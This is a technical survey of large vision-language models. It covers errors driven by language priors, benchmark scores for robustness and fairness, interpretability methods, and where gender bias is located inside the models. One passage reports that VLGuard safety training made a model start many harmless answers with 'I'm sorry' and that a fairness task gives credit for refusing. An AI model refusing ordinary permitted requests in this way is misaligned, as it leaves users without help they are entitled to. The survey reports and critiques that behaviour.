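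On the object task in MultiTrust-X, InternLM-XC2 scored 93.2%, InternVL-Chat 88.8% and Gemini Pro 80.8%. The same models scored 32%, 42% and 8% when they had to locate something in the picture. They were better at recognizing that a scene contains an object, such as a bus, than at locating it. All three models predate 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two methods that reduce such errors. One, visual contrastive decoding, runs the model on both the clean image and a corrupted copy and favours words whose scores depend on the clean one. A simplified version subtracts each word's score with the corrupted image from its score with the clean one. If "fork" scores 5 with both images, while "spoon" scores 4 with the clean image and 1 with the corrupted one, "fork" gets 0 and "spoon" gets 3, so the model writes "spoon". The method assumes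 that any score that remains with the corrupted image comes from the language prior, but a large, obvious fork might still be recognisable in that image.

The other method, RLAIF-V, trains the model on answers that an AI system has rated. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on basic perception from 66.9 to 74.6. But both methods lowered the model's score on misleading inputs, from 48.4 to 38.4 with RLAIF-V and to 39.8 with contrastive decoding.

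### Three explanations for the expected answer

One explanation is that the image encoders are weak. In the altered-object tests, models scored 17.6% on shoe logos but 0.4% on car logos, which take up less of the photograph. But changing the image resolution made little difference, and Moondream-2B, a small model trained explicitly to count, scored 74% on the same animals, so the extra legs are visible enough to count.

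A second explanation is that training rewards guessing. Sim and colleagues cite a study in which a model answered "two" to 51% of counting questions because that number was common in its data. Captions also contribute, since a model can match a caption to a whole image without learning which part each phrase describes. The survey reports that a model trained on 4 million images with labelled regions beat one trained on 129 million with ordinary captions.

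Memorised facts can't fully explain these errors, however. Vo and colleagues drew grids from scratch in which one cell broke a regular pattern of shapes. When models miscounted the odd cell, 56% of their answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. The models had no memorised facts about these grids, so their expectation must have come from the picture itself.

The third explanation is that the encoder detects the change but the language model overrides it. Vo and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because a probe on one small model could recover the leg count from the encoder's output. Larger open models also gave the familiar answer more often. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the 7B version. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered average accuracy by 4.5 points.

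The explanations are compatible. An ideal reasoner would combine what it sees with what it knows by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(5\mid\text{image})}{P(4\mid\text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{image}\mid5)}{P(\text{image}\mid4)}\times\frac{P(5)}{P(4)}$$

Suppose that four legs are 1,000 times as likely as five before the image is considered, and that the encoded image favours five by 50 to 1. Four is then still 20 times as likely as five. Either a sharper encoder or a weaker prior could reverse the answer. LVLMs don't necessarily calculate this way, but the example shows why evidence of a strong prior doesn't rule out a weak encoder.

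An experiment with the backgrounds suggests that both contribute. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the context around the altered part, accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%. But other wrong answers rose from roughly 7% to 27%, as the models often miscounted in new ways without the cue to the familiar answer.

### Robustness and fairness in the same models

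MultiTrust-X scores 30 models from 0 to 100 on several aspects of trustworthiness, with higher scores being better. Its robustness tests use unfamiliar image styles and adversarial attacks. Its fairness tests cover stereotypes and a category labeled "bias and preference".

Models that resisted attacks were not consistently fairer. Hunyuan-V scored 73.6 on adversarial robustness and 35.9 on bias and preference, while Qwen2-VL-Chat scored 39.0 and 70.1. DeepSeek-VL did fairly well on both, with 58.1 and 74.2, so robustness does not have to come with lower fairness.

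Differences between whole models could have many causes, so Zhang and colleagues also applied different fixes to a single model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two fixes replace its image encoder, one with FARE and the other with the similar SimCLIP. Another, VLGuard, is safety training that consists mainly of refusals.

| Version | Adversarial attacks | Unfamiliar images | Stereotypes | Bias and preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
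| Original | 28.5 | 74.1 | 70.6 | 38.5 |
| FARE encoder | 75.0 | 63.9 | 72.4 | 28.8 |
| SimCLIP encoder | 76.4 | 64.5 | 70.0 | 34.3 |
| Contrastive decoding | 29.8 | 75.6 | 67.7 | 28.8 |
| VLGuard training | 34.4 | 75.5 | 86.0 | 82.6 |

The FARE encoder greatly improved the model's robustness to attacks but lowered its bias-and-preference score by almost ten points. It also made the model less robust to unfamiliar images.

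The fall in the fairness score probably has little to do with resistance to attacks, since contrastive decoding lowered the score by the same amount while barely changing that resistance. Two inference-time safety methods also lowered the score to about 30. The stereotype score even rose slightly with FARE.

It is also unclear what the score measures. In one of its three tasks, the model is asked to choose between pictured options, some on political or lifestyle topics, and gets credit for refusing. VLGuard training produced a perfect score on that task, but it also made the model begin many harmless answers with "I'm sorry". A lower score may therefore mean that the model states preferences more readily, without any change in how it treats different groups of people.

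## How large models carry image information to the answer, 2023–2026

When an LVLM counts four legs on a five-legged dog, researchers can't tell from the answer alone where the model lost the information about the fifth leg. Since 2023 they have tried to trace image information through the language model layer by layer, mostly in open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

### Swapping one activation

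Activation patching tests whether a particular internal activation affects the answer. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect, and Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, used pictures of black dots. Suppose the clean picture has three dots and the changed picture has five. The standard procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean picture and store its activations.
2. Run it on the changed picture and record the score for "3" minus the score for "5".
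3. Run the changed picture again, but replace one activation, such as the vector at one token position in layer 10, with the stored one. All later layers then compute from the replacement.
4. Check how far the score difference has moved back towards its clean value.

If $D$ is the score difference in each run, the share of the answer recovered is

$$\frac{D_{\text{swapped}}-D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{changed}}}$$

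For example, if the value is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the changed run and 2 after the swap, the share is 6/8, or 75%. The shares for different activations don't have to add up to 100%, because several of them may carry the same information.

Che and colleagues ran the swap in the other direction. They put activations from the five-dot run into the three-dot run and counted how often the answer flipped to five, which they call the overwrite rate. This measure is easier to understand but cruder, because a swap that moved the difference from 4 to 0.5 would count as no effect, although it covered almost half the distance.

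Choosing the changed image is difficult in either version. If the change is random noise, a swap may help only because it removes something absent from the training data. A different photograph changes the background and lighting along with the object, and a swap could restore any of these. Che and colleagues kept the layout of the dots and changed only their number. Even so, if all the dots are the same size, five cover more of the picture than three, so a swap might carry the covered area instead of the count. Ordinary photographs rarely come in such closely matched pairs, which is also a problem for tests of social bias.

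In 2023, Palit and colleagues adapted this kind of causal test to BLIP, an earlier vision-language model, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024). Palit's team and Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) both linked image patches to specific words in the output, according to *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026).

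### Information at the object's own positions

The image encoder mixes the patches through attention before the visual tokens reach the language model, so information about a dog could be in any token. Neo and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 by replacing selected visual tokens with an average token, computed from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then asked the model to describe the picture, say whether it contained a particular object, and answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?". The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

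| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's own | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object's own and adjacent | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Highest gradient-based scores | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Replacing register tokens, which are background tokens with unusually long vectors, had little effect, although earlier work had suggested that they hold information about the whole image. The model needed the tokens at the object's location, and the neighbouring tokens also mattered a great deal, so "the object's own positions" has to include a margin of about one patch.

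This evidence is causal but covers only selected cases. Neo and colleagues kept only pictures in which the model named the object and stopped naming it when noise covered it. They therefore excluded every picture in which the model would have guessed the object from the scene, where language priors matter most. The team collected 4,318 pictures, but the LLaVA-1.5 results for the object and register tokens in the first two tests appear to come from only 39, because the published percentages are all multiples of 1/39. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, gave similar results.

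### Reading visual tokens as words

The logit lens shows which words an intermediate activation would favour if the model stopped there. It takes the vector $h_l(i)$ at position $i$ after layer $l$ and applies the model's own output matrix $U$, which normally acts only on the last layer:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,h_l(i)\big)$$

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same computation for a single patch. The result is a probability for every word piece in the vocabulary.

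Neo and colleagues found that in LLaVA's later layers, many visual tokens decoded to words for what their patch showed, sometimes in detail. Patches of a patterned sweater, for example, gave "cross" and "diam", presumably the start of "diamond". There was no strong reason to expect this, because LLaVA was trained to predict the next word only at text positions, not at the positions of visual tokens.

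In 170 photographs with fairly large objects, only 23.7% of the object's patches decoded to the correct class name, on average at layer 25.7 of 33. For Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was 6.5%. The team chose the best layer separately for each photograph, which raised both figures. However, the scoring was strict, since a patch that decoded to "sweater" would count as a miss if the label was "person".

Later work has found the same progression. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens sampled from a plate were uninformative in the early layers and decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. However, late layers can also be hard to read. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that visual tokens there often decoded to commas, "a" or "in". Removing a component that the visual tokens share with text in general made the same patches decode to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".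 An uninformative logit-lens result is therefore weak evidence that a token lacks information.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentLens* that the method is wrong to compare visual tokens with the output matrix, which has one vector per word piece whatever the sentence. Inside the model, the vector for "stories" differs between a sentence about a tall building and one about books. LatentLens therefore runs about three million image captions through the language model and stores the vectors of their words at several layers. For each visual token, it finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity and returns the captions they came from.

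LatentLens gave interpretable descriptions for 68% of visual tokens across 15 models and all the layers studied. The logit lens did so for 24%, and comparing the tokens with the model's input embeddings did so for 32%. Much of the difference comes from the early layers. In the later layers of models built on OLMo, an open language model, the logit lens reached 60% to 80%.

The definition of "interpretable" is generous. GPT-5 judged the words, and one suitable word among the top five was enough, even if it named something elsewhere in the picture. Its judgments agreed fairly well with people's (Cohen's kappa of 0.68). The captions may give LatentLens an advantage because they describe ordinary scenes, so a word taken from them is more likely than a random word piece to fit some part of a photograph. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of captions may influence the result.

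More surprisingly, even before the first layer, visual tokens resembled text vectors from the middle of the language model, around layers 8 to 16, more than they resembled plain word embeddings. In nine of the models, the researchers had trained only the connector, so the language model had not adapted to images. The resemblance may help explain why a small connector is enough to attach an image encoder to a finished language model.

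LatentLens has been tested on larger models than most of these methods have. The interpretable share was 78% for Molmo-72B but only 33% to 35% for two models with 32 and 34 billion parameters. The method describes only similarity, and Krojer and colleagues say they did not study whether its descriptions are related to the model's answers.

### How the picture changes inside the language model

Through attention, text positions receive image information from the image tokens' value vectors. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested these vectors directly on visual tasks such as separating an object from its background and finding matching points in two photographs.

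In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, information useful for segmentation built up until layers 14 and 15 and then dropped steeply. For matching points, the best value vectors scored 46.1%, compared with 36.9% for the visual tokens entering the language model. The language model seems to refine the visual information it receives, and results from two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were consistent with this. But Liu and colleagues compared the best result over all heads and layers with a single input, which favours the value vectors.

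This timing differs from the logit lens results for another LLaVA model, where object names became clearest at about layer 25. The two methods measure different things. Unlike naming an object, outlining it requires precise information about its edges, so a later layer can hold a clearer name for the object but a poorer record of its shape. Like probes, these tests can't show whether the model uses what the vectors contain. Liu and colleagues report that in 33.3% of the art-style questions in BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, the correct information was present inside the language model but didn't reach the output.

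The order of the picture and the question in the prompt also matters. In many LVLMs each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the question can change the visual tokens only if it comes before the picture. Song and colleagues studied this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, using pictures of coloured shapes. A probe could predict from a shape's visual tokens whether the question concerned that shape. Its accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. Accuracy stayed at chance with control texts that mentioned the objects but asked nothing.

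To test whether the model used this mark, they compared a shape's vectors when the question concerned it and when it didn't, and averaged the difference. They then added this direction to the vectors of other shapes. In a picture with one green shape, adding it to a blue cross made the model answer "2" when asked how many green shapes there were. Such interventions worked in about 60% of cases for counting questions and nearly always for yes/no and spatial questions. Random directions of the same length did worse. Directions from the synthetic shapes also worked on 100 photographs.

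This is good causal evidence that the direction can control the answer. It is weaker evidence of how much the direction normally contributes, because the team applied it across blocks of 15 layers and tuned its strength for the best effect.

### From the visual tokens to the answer

An LVLM predicts its next word from the vector at the last position of the prompt, so image information has to reach that position. Neo and colleagues traced the route in LLaVA-1.5 by blocking attention. To stop one token from attending to another, they set the attention score to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero.

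Researchers blocked the last position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours in groups of layers. This had no effect in the first ten layers, but in layers 15 to 24 it reduced performance on 100 open questions to 82% of its original level. They concluded that the model takes object information directly from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers. An earlier study had suggested that LLaVA first gathers a summary in the last row of visual tokens, but blocking attention to that row changed nothing.

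Direct transfer is only part of the explanation, though. When the object's tokens were blocked in every layer, performance was still 67% of its original level. Replacing the same tokens had eliminated 87% of the correct answers to open questions, so the information must often have taken another route. One possible route is through the words of the question, because they can attend to the object and the last position can attend to them.

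For counting, Che and colleagues found a similar change in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They swapped activations between 100 pairs of dot pictures, one group of tokens at a time. Up to about layer 15, swapping all the image tokens usually changed the answer. After that, the influence of the image tokens fell sharply, and the influence of the last prompt token rose to a peak at layer 23. Swapping the words of the instruction had a negligible effect.

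Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because swapping every image token before the first layer is the same as showing the model the other picture, and after the last layer only the final position determines the next word. But the information did not have to move from the image tokens to the final position in layers 15 to 22, or to stay only briefly in the instruction tokens. The logit lens results were consistent with these findings. At the final position, the correct number entered the top ten words between layers 19 and 26 and ranked first in layers 27 and 28.

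Swapping is more useful than probing here because the pictures are so simple. Che and colleagues point out that a linear probe can read the number of dots with over 99% accuracy before the language model has processed anything, yet the same model counted them correctly only 76% of the time.

### Circuits for a task

A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out a task. In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), Nikankin and colleagues compared the circuits for the same tasks posed in pictures and in words, and found that they differ. Song and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the internal representations of images and text become partly aligned. The two findings are compatible, since different components can produce similar results.

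Che and colleagues looked for the circuit for counting by swapping the output of one attention head at a time. For 43 of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the swap changed the score difference by more than 0.05. To find out what these heads contribute, the team used a method they call HeadLens, which applies a learned transformation to convert a single head's output into the form the last layer expects, so that it can be read as words.

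Some heads in layers 18 to 24 attended to the dots and decoded to number words. One of them, given three dots, produced the Chinese character for "three". Other heads in later layers also decoded to the right number but attended little to the image, so they probably received the count from earlier heads. Another late head decoded to "1" whenever the picture contained any object.

Each swap shows that a head influences the answer, but not how much of the counting the 43 heads do together. Che and colleagues consider a complete circuit intractable in a model of this size, partly because backup heads can take over when one fails. Calling the heads they found a "circuit" therefore somewhat overstates the result.

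They also used the findings to improve the models. They trained on 8,000 synthetic pictures, guided the attention of the relevant layers towards the objects, and sharpened the attention of the counting heads. Accuracy on realistic generated pictures rose from 73.5% to 84.8%, and on a set of real photographs from 58.8% to 64.2%. Ordinary training on the same pictures, without any knowledge of the circuit, reached 79.8% and 61.7%, which is more than half of each gain, so the total gains overstate the support for the circuit.

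The evidence that counting shares components with other tasks is stronger. More than a third of the 20 most important attention heads for counting were also among the 20 most important for tasks that require reasoning. Two random sets of 20 heads would share about 0.5 heads on average. Recognising colours used mostly different heads.

### Transcoders

Attention heads are only part of a circuit, because the feed-forward networks process the information too. A transcoder, the SAE-like network that Ding and colleagues used to trace features in icons, imitates one of these networks. For an input $x$ it computes

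$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training makes $\hat y$ as close as possible to the real network's output. As in a TopK SAE, each output is a sum of a few features.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained one transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B's language model, with about 164,000 features per layer and 48 active at a time. They replaced the original networks with the transcoders and, for a given picture and prompt, held the attention weights and the other nonlinear steps fixed. The input to each feature is then exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens and the transcoders' errors, so the researchers can graph how these feed into one another.

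The graphs are large, so the software keeps only the most influential nodes, enough to account for 80% of the total influence. People then name the features, group similar ones, and call the simplified graph the circuit.

In one test, the prompt was "This is the planet" and the picture showed Mars. Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on those they had found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the final output changed to concepts related to Earth, which shows that the features can control the answer in the altered model. All the interventions used this model, which has transcoders in place of the original networks, so they don't directly show that the original model works the same way.

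Yang's team also traced how the model processed a picture of a six-fingered hand, which it described as having five fingers. Features for "hand" were strong and activated features for "five", while the visual features for six were weak. The team attributes the error to both the encoder, which emphasises the general idea of a hand, and the language model, which amplifies it. This matches the combined explanation for the five-legged dogs, but it is only one case, and the team already knew the error when interpreting it.

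They also report that features responding to both the visual and the verbal form of a concept appeared only from about layer 20. This need not contradict the LatentLens finding that visual tokens resembled text from the start, because a nearest neighbour only has to be closer than the alternatives and can still be far away, whereas a shared feature has to be active for both kinds of input. Krojer and colleagues also found that similarity to the nearest neighbour usually grew in deeper layers.

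Circuit tracing still takes a lot of computation and is hard to check. Training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100 processors, and analysing the features of a single graph takes about 20 processor-hours more. Yang and colleagues studied one model, with 4 billion parameters. They say that relying on human judgement makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

### Heat maps for whole answers

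Heat maps need far fewer resources and don't require anyone to name a feature. Older methods explain one output at a time, but an LVLM may write several sentences. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) extends the gradient-weighted method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf to whole answers. It gives more weight to heads and layers with stronger gradients, favours later layers, and combines the maps for all the words in the answer. Words count for more if the model gave them a high probability and if they depend on the question.

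Shen tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the usual deletion test and an insertion test, restoring patches to a blurred picture in order of relevance. Confidence in the original answer is scaled so that it is 0 for the blurred picture and 1 for the intact one. The table gives the average confidence while up to 30% of the patches change, and each map's rank correlation with maps from people answering the same questions.

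| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.723 | 0.249 | 0.015 |
| Chefer's method, all layers | 0.896 | 0.194 | −0.153 |
| Chefer's method, last 12 layers | 0.719 | 0.321 | 0.171 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.617 | 0.424 | 0.250 |
| Maps from people | 0.589 | 0.502 | n/a |

Chefer's method outperformed raw attention on LXMERT, but on this much deeper model it did worse unless limited to the last layers. GLIMPSE did better than all the other automatic maps, but it relies heavily on its built-in preference for later layers. Without that preference, its agreement with people on another measure fell from 1.01 to −0.21.

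The last row is a problem for the test itself, because the human maps scored best even though they contain no information about the model's computation. Shen treats them as an approximation of an ideal explanation, but their scores also show that a map can do well by marking the part of the picture that answers the question, whether or not it traces how the model got there. Deletion gives causal evidence that a region matters to the answer, but it can't show how the information travelled. These are also Shen's own tests, with settings chosen for the best scores.

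### Written reasons

An LVLM can also generate a written explanation of its answer, even if it is a closed model that gives no access to its activations. In one of Shen's examples, the model labeled a tennis court as clay and cited its orange surface and visible lines, which the heat map also highlighted. In another, it labeled a restroom as being for both sexes "as it includes urinals and sinks", although urinals point to a men's room. The heat map for that answer highlighted the sinks and largely missed the urinal.

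Such comparisons are weak tests of faithfulness. GLIMPSE combines the maps of every word in the response, including the words of the reason. If the model writes "orange surface", the region it used to write those words will appear on the map, whether or not it affected the answer. In the tennis example, the reason also came after the answer, so it can't have caused the answer, because an LVLM generates one word at a time.

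A better test is to alter the picture. If the orange surface was the reason, recolouring it blue should change the answer, while changing other details should have little effect. Reasoning written before the answer needs a further test, because it can influence the answer. Even reasoning that improves accuracy may omit something that decided the answer, such as a stereotype or a familiar number of legs. To test whether a particular step mattered, a researcher can change it, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.

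## Tracing bias and ignored evidence inside the models, 2024–2026

A benchmark can show that a model labels female doctors as nurses or calls a blue banana yellow, but not which part of the network is responsible. Since 2024, several teams have looked for the sources of both faults by running causal tests and reading internal activations. Their answers often differ, mainly because they changed different inputs or components.

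### How much gender bias comes from the picture

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a change into an indirect effect, which passes through a chosen component, and a direct effect, which bypasses it. Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, applied it to GLIP, a model that finds objects in a photograph from a typed list of categories. They measured gender bias by comparing false alarms:

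$$\text{Bias}=\sum_{o}\big|\mathrm{FPR}(o,\text{men})-\mathrm{FPR}(o,\text{women})\big|$$

Here $\mathrm{FPR}(o,\text{men})$ is how often GLIP detects object $o$ in pictures of men that don't contain it. GLIP falsely detected furniture and pets more often in pictures of women, and vehicles more often in pictures of men.

On COCO photographs, the bias was 1.434. Masking the person's pixels reduced it by 33%, to 0.967, while replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text reduced it by 15%, to 1.212. On a smaller dataset, PASCAL-SENTENCE, the reductions were 13% and 6%. The image therefore contributed about twice as much as the text, though neither accounted for most of the bias. Weng's team also left the input unchanged and set only the image encoder's attention heads to the values they have when the person is masked. This produced about 53% of the effect of masking the person.

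The comparison favours the image, because GLIP's text input is a list of categories and contains little gender information to remove. Masking a person also hides their clothes, pose and anything they are holding, any of which could cause false alarms on its own. Even an unbiased model would score above zero. When Weng and colleagues split the pictures of men into two random halves, the halves differed by 0.278 on COCO and 0.341 on PASCAL-SENTENCE, where the full gender score was only 0.763.

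Blurring gender information inside the image encoder cut gender bias by 22% on COCO and 9% on PASCAL-SENTENCE, with little reported loss of performance. The equivalent change to the text encoder cut it by 8% and 1%.

### Attention heads that carry gender in CLIP

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for individual attention heads linked to demographic bias. They used Gandelsman and colleagues' method of splitting CLIP's image embedding into one contribution per head. For each head and occupation, they averaged the contributions over all photographs of people in that occupation, then compared the average with text embeddings for the occupation and for groups such as "female person". A head became a candidate if its average matched one group clearly better than the others and also had some similarity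 to the occupation.

The test used 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. CLIP labelled 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. Yasser's team summarised such differences with Cramér's V:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of photographs, $G$ the number of groups, $K$ the number of predicted labels, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts are from those expected if gender made no difference. Suppose CLIP labels 60 of 100 male doctors as doctors and the rest as nurses, but only 20 of 100 female doctors as doctors. Then $\chi^2$ is 33.3 and V is 0.41. V would be 0 if both groups received the same mix of labels, and 1 if they never received the same label.

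Replacing the outputs of four heads in the last layers with their averages lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362, a reduction of 5%, and raised accuracy by 0.42%. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers did not have this effect. However, the team had tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and kept the one that gave the lowest V on these photographs without reducing accuracy. They did no such search for the random heads, so the comparison favors the selected heads, and the result needs confirmation on new photographs.

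Age bias was harder to locate, and removing the candidate heads had weaker and less consistent effects. Yasser and colleagues offer the method for diagnosing bias but don't recommend using it to repair a model, because removing a head can shift the bias towards another group.

### Neutral descriptions and male guesses

CLIP's labels make its gender bias visible, but an LVLM can avoid mentioning gender. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) compared what four open models wrote with the associations in their activations. They generated 60 pictures of faceless or obscured people for each of 15 occupations, and a human checker discarded any with visible signs of gender.

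When asked to describe what the person was doing, the two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA-1.6 sometimes did, calling 80% of delivery drivers and 57% of cleaners men. The researchers then asked each model to guess "male" or "female" in one word. The table shows the percentage of male guesses for eight of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women in US workforce (%) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
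|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7.0 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Florist | 66.0 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Librarian | 84.9 | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The models guessed "male" for 88% to 97% of hairdressers. In one example, Qwen2-VL wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, then guessed that the florist was male.

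Qwen2-VL guessed "female" for 37% of pilots but only 12% of hairdressers, so occupational stereotypes alone don't explain the guesses. Details of the pictures probably mattered too, since a faceless figure's build or posture can still suggest a gender. Comparing the guesses with those of people who saw the same pictures would help to separate that effect from a tendency to guess "male" by default.

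### A score for hidden associations

To measure associations inside the models, Marin-Llobet and colleagues defined the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS). It uses LatentLens, which compares visual tokens with text vectors, to find the $k$ gendered words closest to each token in a balanced list of words such as "father" and "mother". For visual token $t$ at layer $l$, the score is

$$\mathrm{LALS}(t,l)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(t,l)} g_i$$

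where $N_k(t,l)$ is the set of nearest words, and $g_i$ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. The researchers used 20 words. If 14 are female and 6 male, the score is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. The score for a whole picture is the average over the 5% of tokens with the largest scores in either direction.

For firefighters and construction workers, the score leaned male from the early layers to the last. For nurses and makeup artists, it leaned female, peaked about 70% to 80% of the way through the network, and then declined without becoming male. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers but fell sharply towards the end, sometimes becoming male. Most of the models' guesses for these three occupations were male.

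Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the late layers filter out female associations and let male ones through. As further evidence, they note that no occupation that leaned male internally received mostly female guesses. But with the four models' guesses combined, only nurses and makeup artists received mostly female guesses, so at most two of the 15 occupations could have shown that pattern.

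The late drop also appeared in the base version of Qwen2-VL, before instruction tuning, though it was milder. Instruction tuning therefore seems to strengthen the asymmetry without creating it. When the team gave the tuned model the name of a female-stereotyped occupation without a picture, the female association grew in the late layers. Colour also affected the score. A pink hat roughly halved the male association of construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female association of nurses compared with blue scrubs.

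### What the controls establish

LALS did well on basic checks. It was near zero for pictures without people, and in a kitchen scene with a man and a woman, it leaned male at the man's location and female at the woman's. Randomly relabelling the words as male or female removed 98% of the signal.

LALS agreed only moderately with a trained probe. The probe told visibly male from visibly female people with 94.5% accuracy at layer 16 and 97% at layer 4. On the ambiguous pictures, its estimates correlated with LALS at 0.52, so each measure accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the other. The published p-value of 0.003 implies the comparison covered about 30 data points. The researchers expected a moderate correlation because the probe had learned from visible signs of gender, while LALS also picks up clothes and surroundings. This explanation is plausible, but it means a female LALS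 score can reflect a setting, such as a flower shop, as well as the person's perceived gender.

The check with real photographs was also small, with ten pictures per condition. The team compared how LALS changed from layer to layer in real and generated pictures. The correlation was 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses, but the result for nurses was not statistically significant. Judging by the p-values, each comparison covered only about seven layers.

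Interventions gave stronger evidence that the associations affect the guesses. At layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, the researchers removed a gender direction from the visual tokens. Female guesses fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, with 20 pictures per occupation. In another test, they added the average difference in activations between pictures of visibly female and visibly male people. For three occupations in which the models had mostly guessed that the workers were male, this raised Qwen2-VL's female guesses from about 22% to 100%. Adding a random direction of the same length had almost no effect.

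These tests show that gender information in the middle layers can change the guess, but they don't show that the late drop causes the male guesses. By the late layers, the answer may no longer depend much on the visual tokens, as Che and colleagues found for counting. Adding the female direction to late layers had no effect either, although the change was small relative to the activations there. The middle layers may instead pass on a weak female association that a stronger male default in the language model outweighs. Marin-Llobet and colleagues leave the cause of the drop open.

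Hidden associations could also matter when they don't affect any written answer, because developers reuse embeddings for search and ranking. In a preliminary search test, 70% to 80% of the reference pictures that most closely matched florists and preschool teachers showed women. But the reference pictures mostly showed women indoors and men outdoors, so the matches may reflect the setting.

### Sensitive layers and where to intervene

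In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked LVLMs questions such as "Is there a female doctor in the photo?", once with the right gender and once with the wrong one. During the wrong-gender run, they partly replaced one layer's activations with those from the right-gender run and measured the effect on the score for "yes". In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this replacement produced 33% of the total effect of changing the gender word when made at the first language layer and 65% when made at the last.

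Zhao's team found that the language layers were the most sensitive overall, but their test changed only a word in the question, which was likely to affect those layers most. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding by Weng's team, which changed the picture and the text in separate tests, that images contribute more than text to GLIP's bias.

The results for LLaVA's image encoder are harder to explain. Swapping its activations reportedly accounted for 34% to 35% of the effect. But the encoder doesn't receive the question, so its activations should be the same in both runs and swapping them should have no effect. Swapping had almost no effect in the image encoder of InstructBLIP, another LVLM. The rise across LLaVA's language layers is therefore more informative than the percentages.

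InstructBLIP's language layers were the most sensitive when the question included an occupation, but its vision layers were the most sensitive when the question did not. Zhao and colleagues stress that their main results come from forced replacements. Their estimates of the natural indirect effect, which applies when nobody intervenes, were close to zero, although their tables list larger values under the same abbreviation.

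To test whether sensitive layers are good places to reduce bias, the team weakened the feed-forward networks in six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one at a time. A layer's sensitivity correlated only weakly with the change in bias (0.33), and with six layers that could easily be chance. Weakening layer 16, the second most sensitive, changed almost nothing.

It is also unclear whether bias rose or fell. The bias score is the average probability of "yes" to the question with the wrong gender, yet the paper counts an increase in this score as a reduction in bias. Zhao and colleagues also warn that weakening the vision layers may only have damaged the model's ability to use the picture. Their results call for caution about other attempts to locate bias, because intervening on a layer can change the measured bias even if that layer is neither the origin of the bias nor the best place to correct it.

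### Pictures that are perceived but overruled

Findings on language priors also often conflict. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the difficulty of tracing a prior's effect through a model, and proposes following that effect through four stages of inference.

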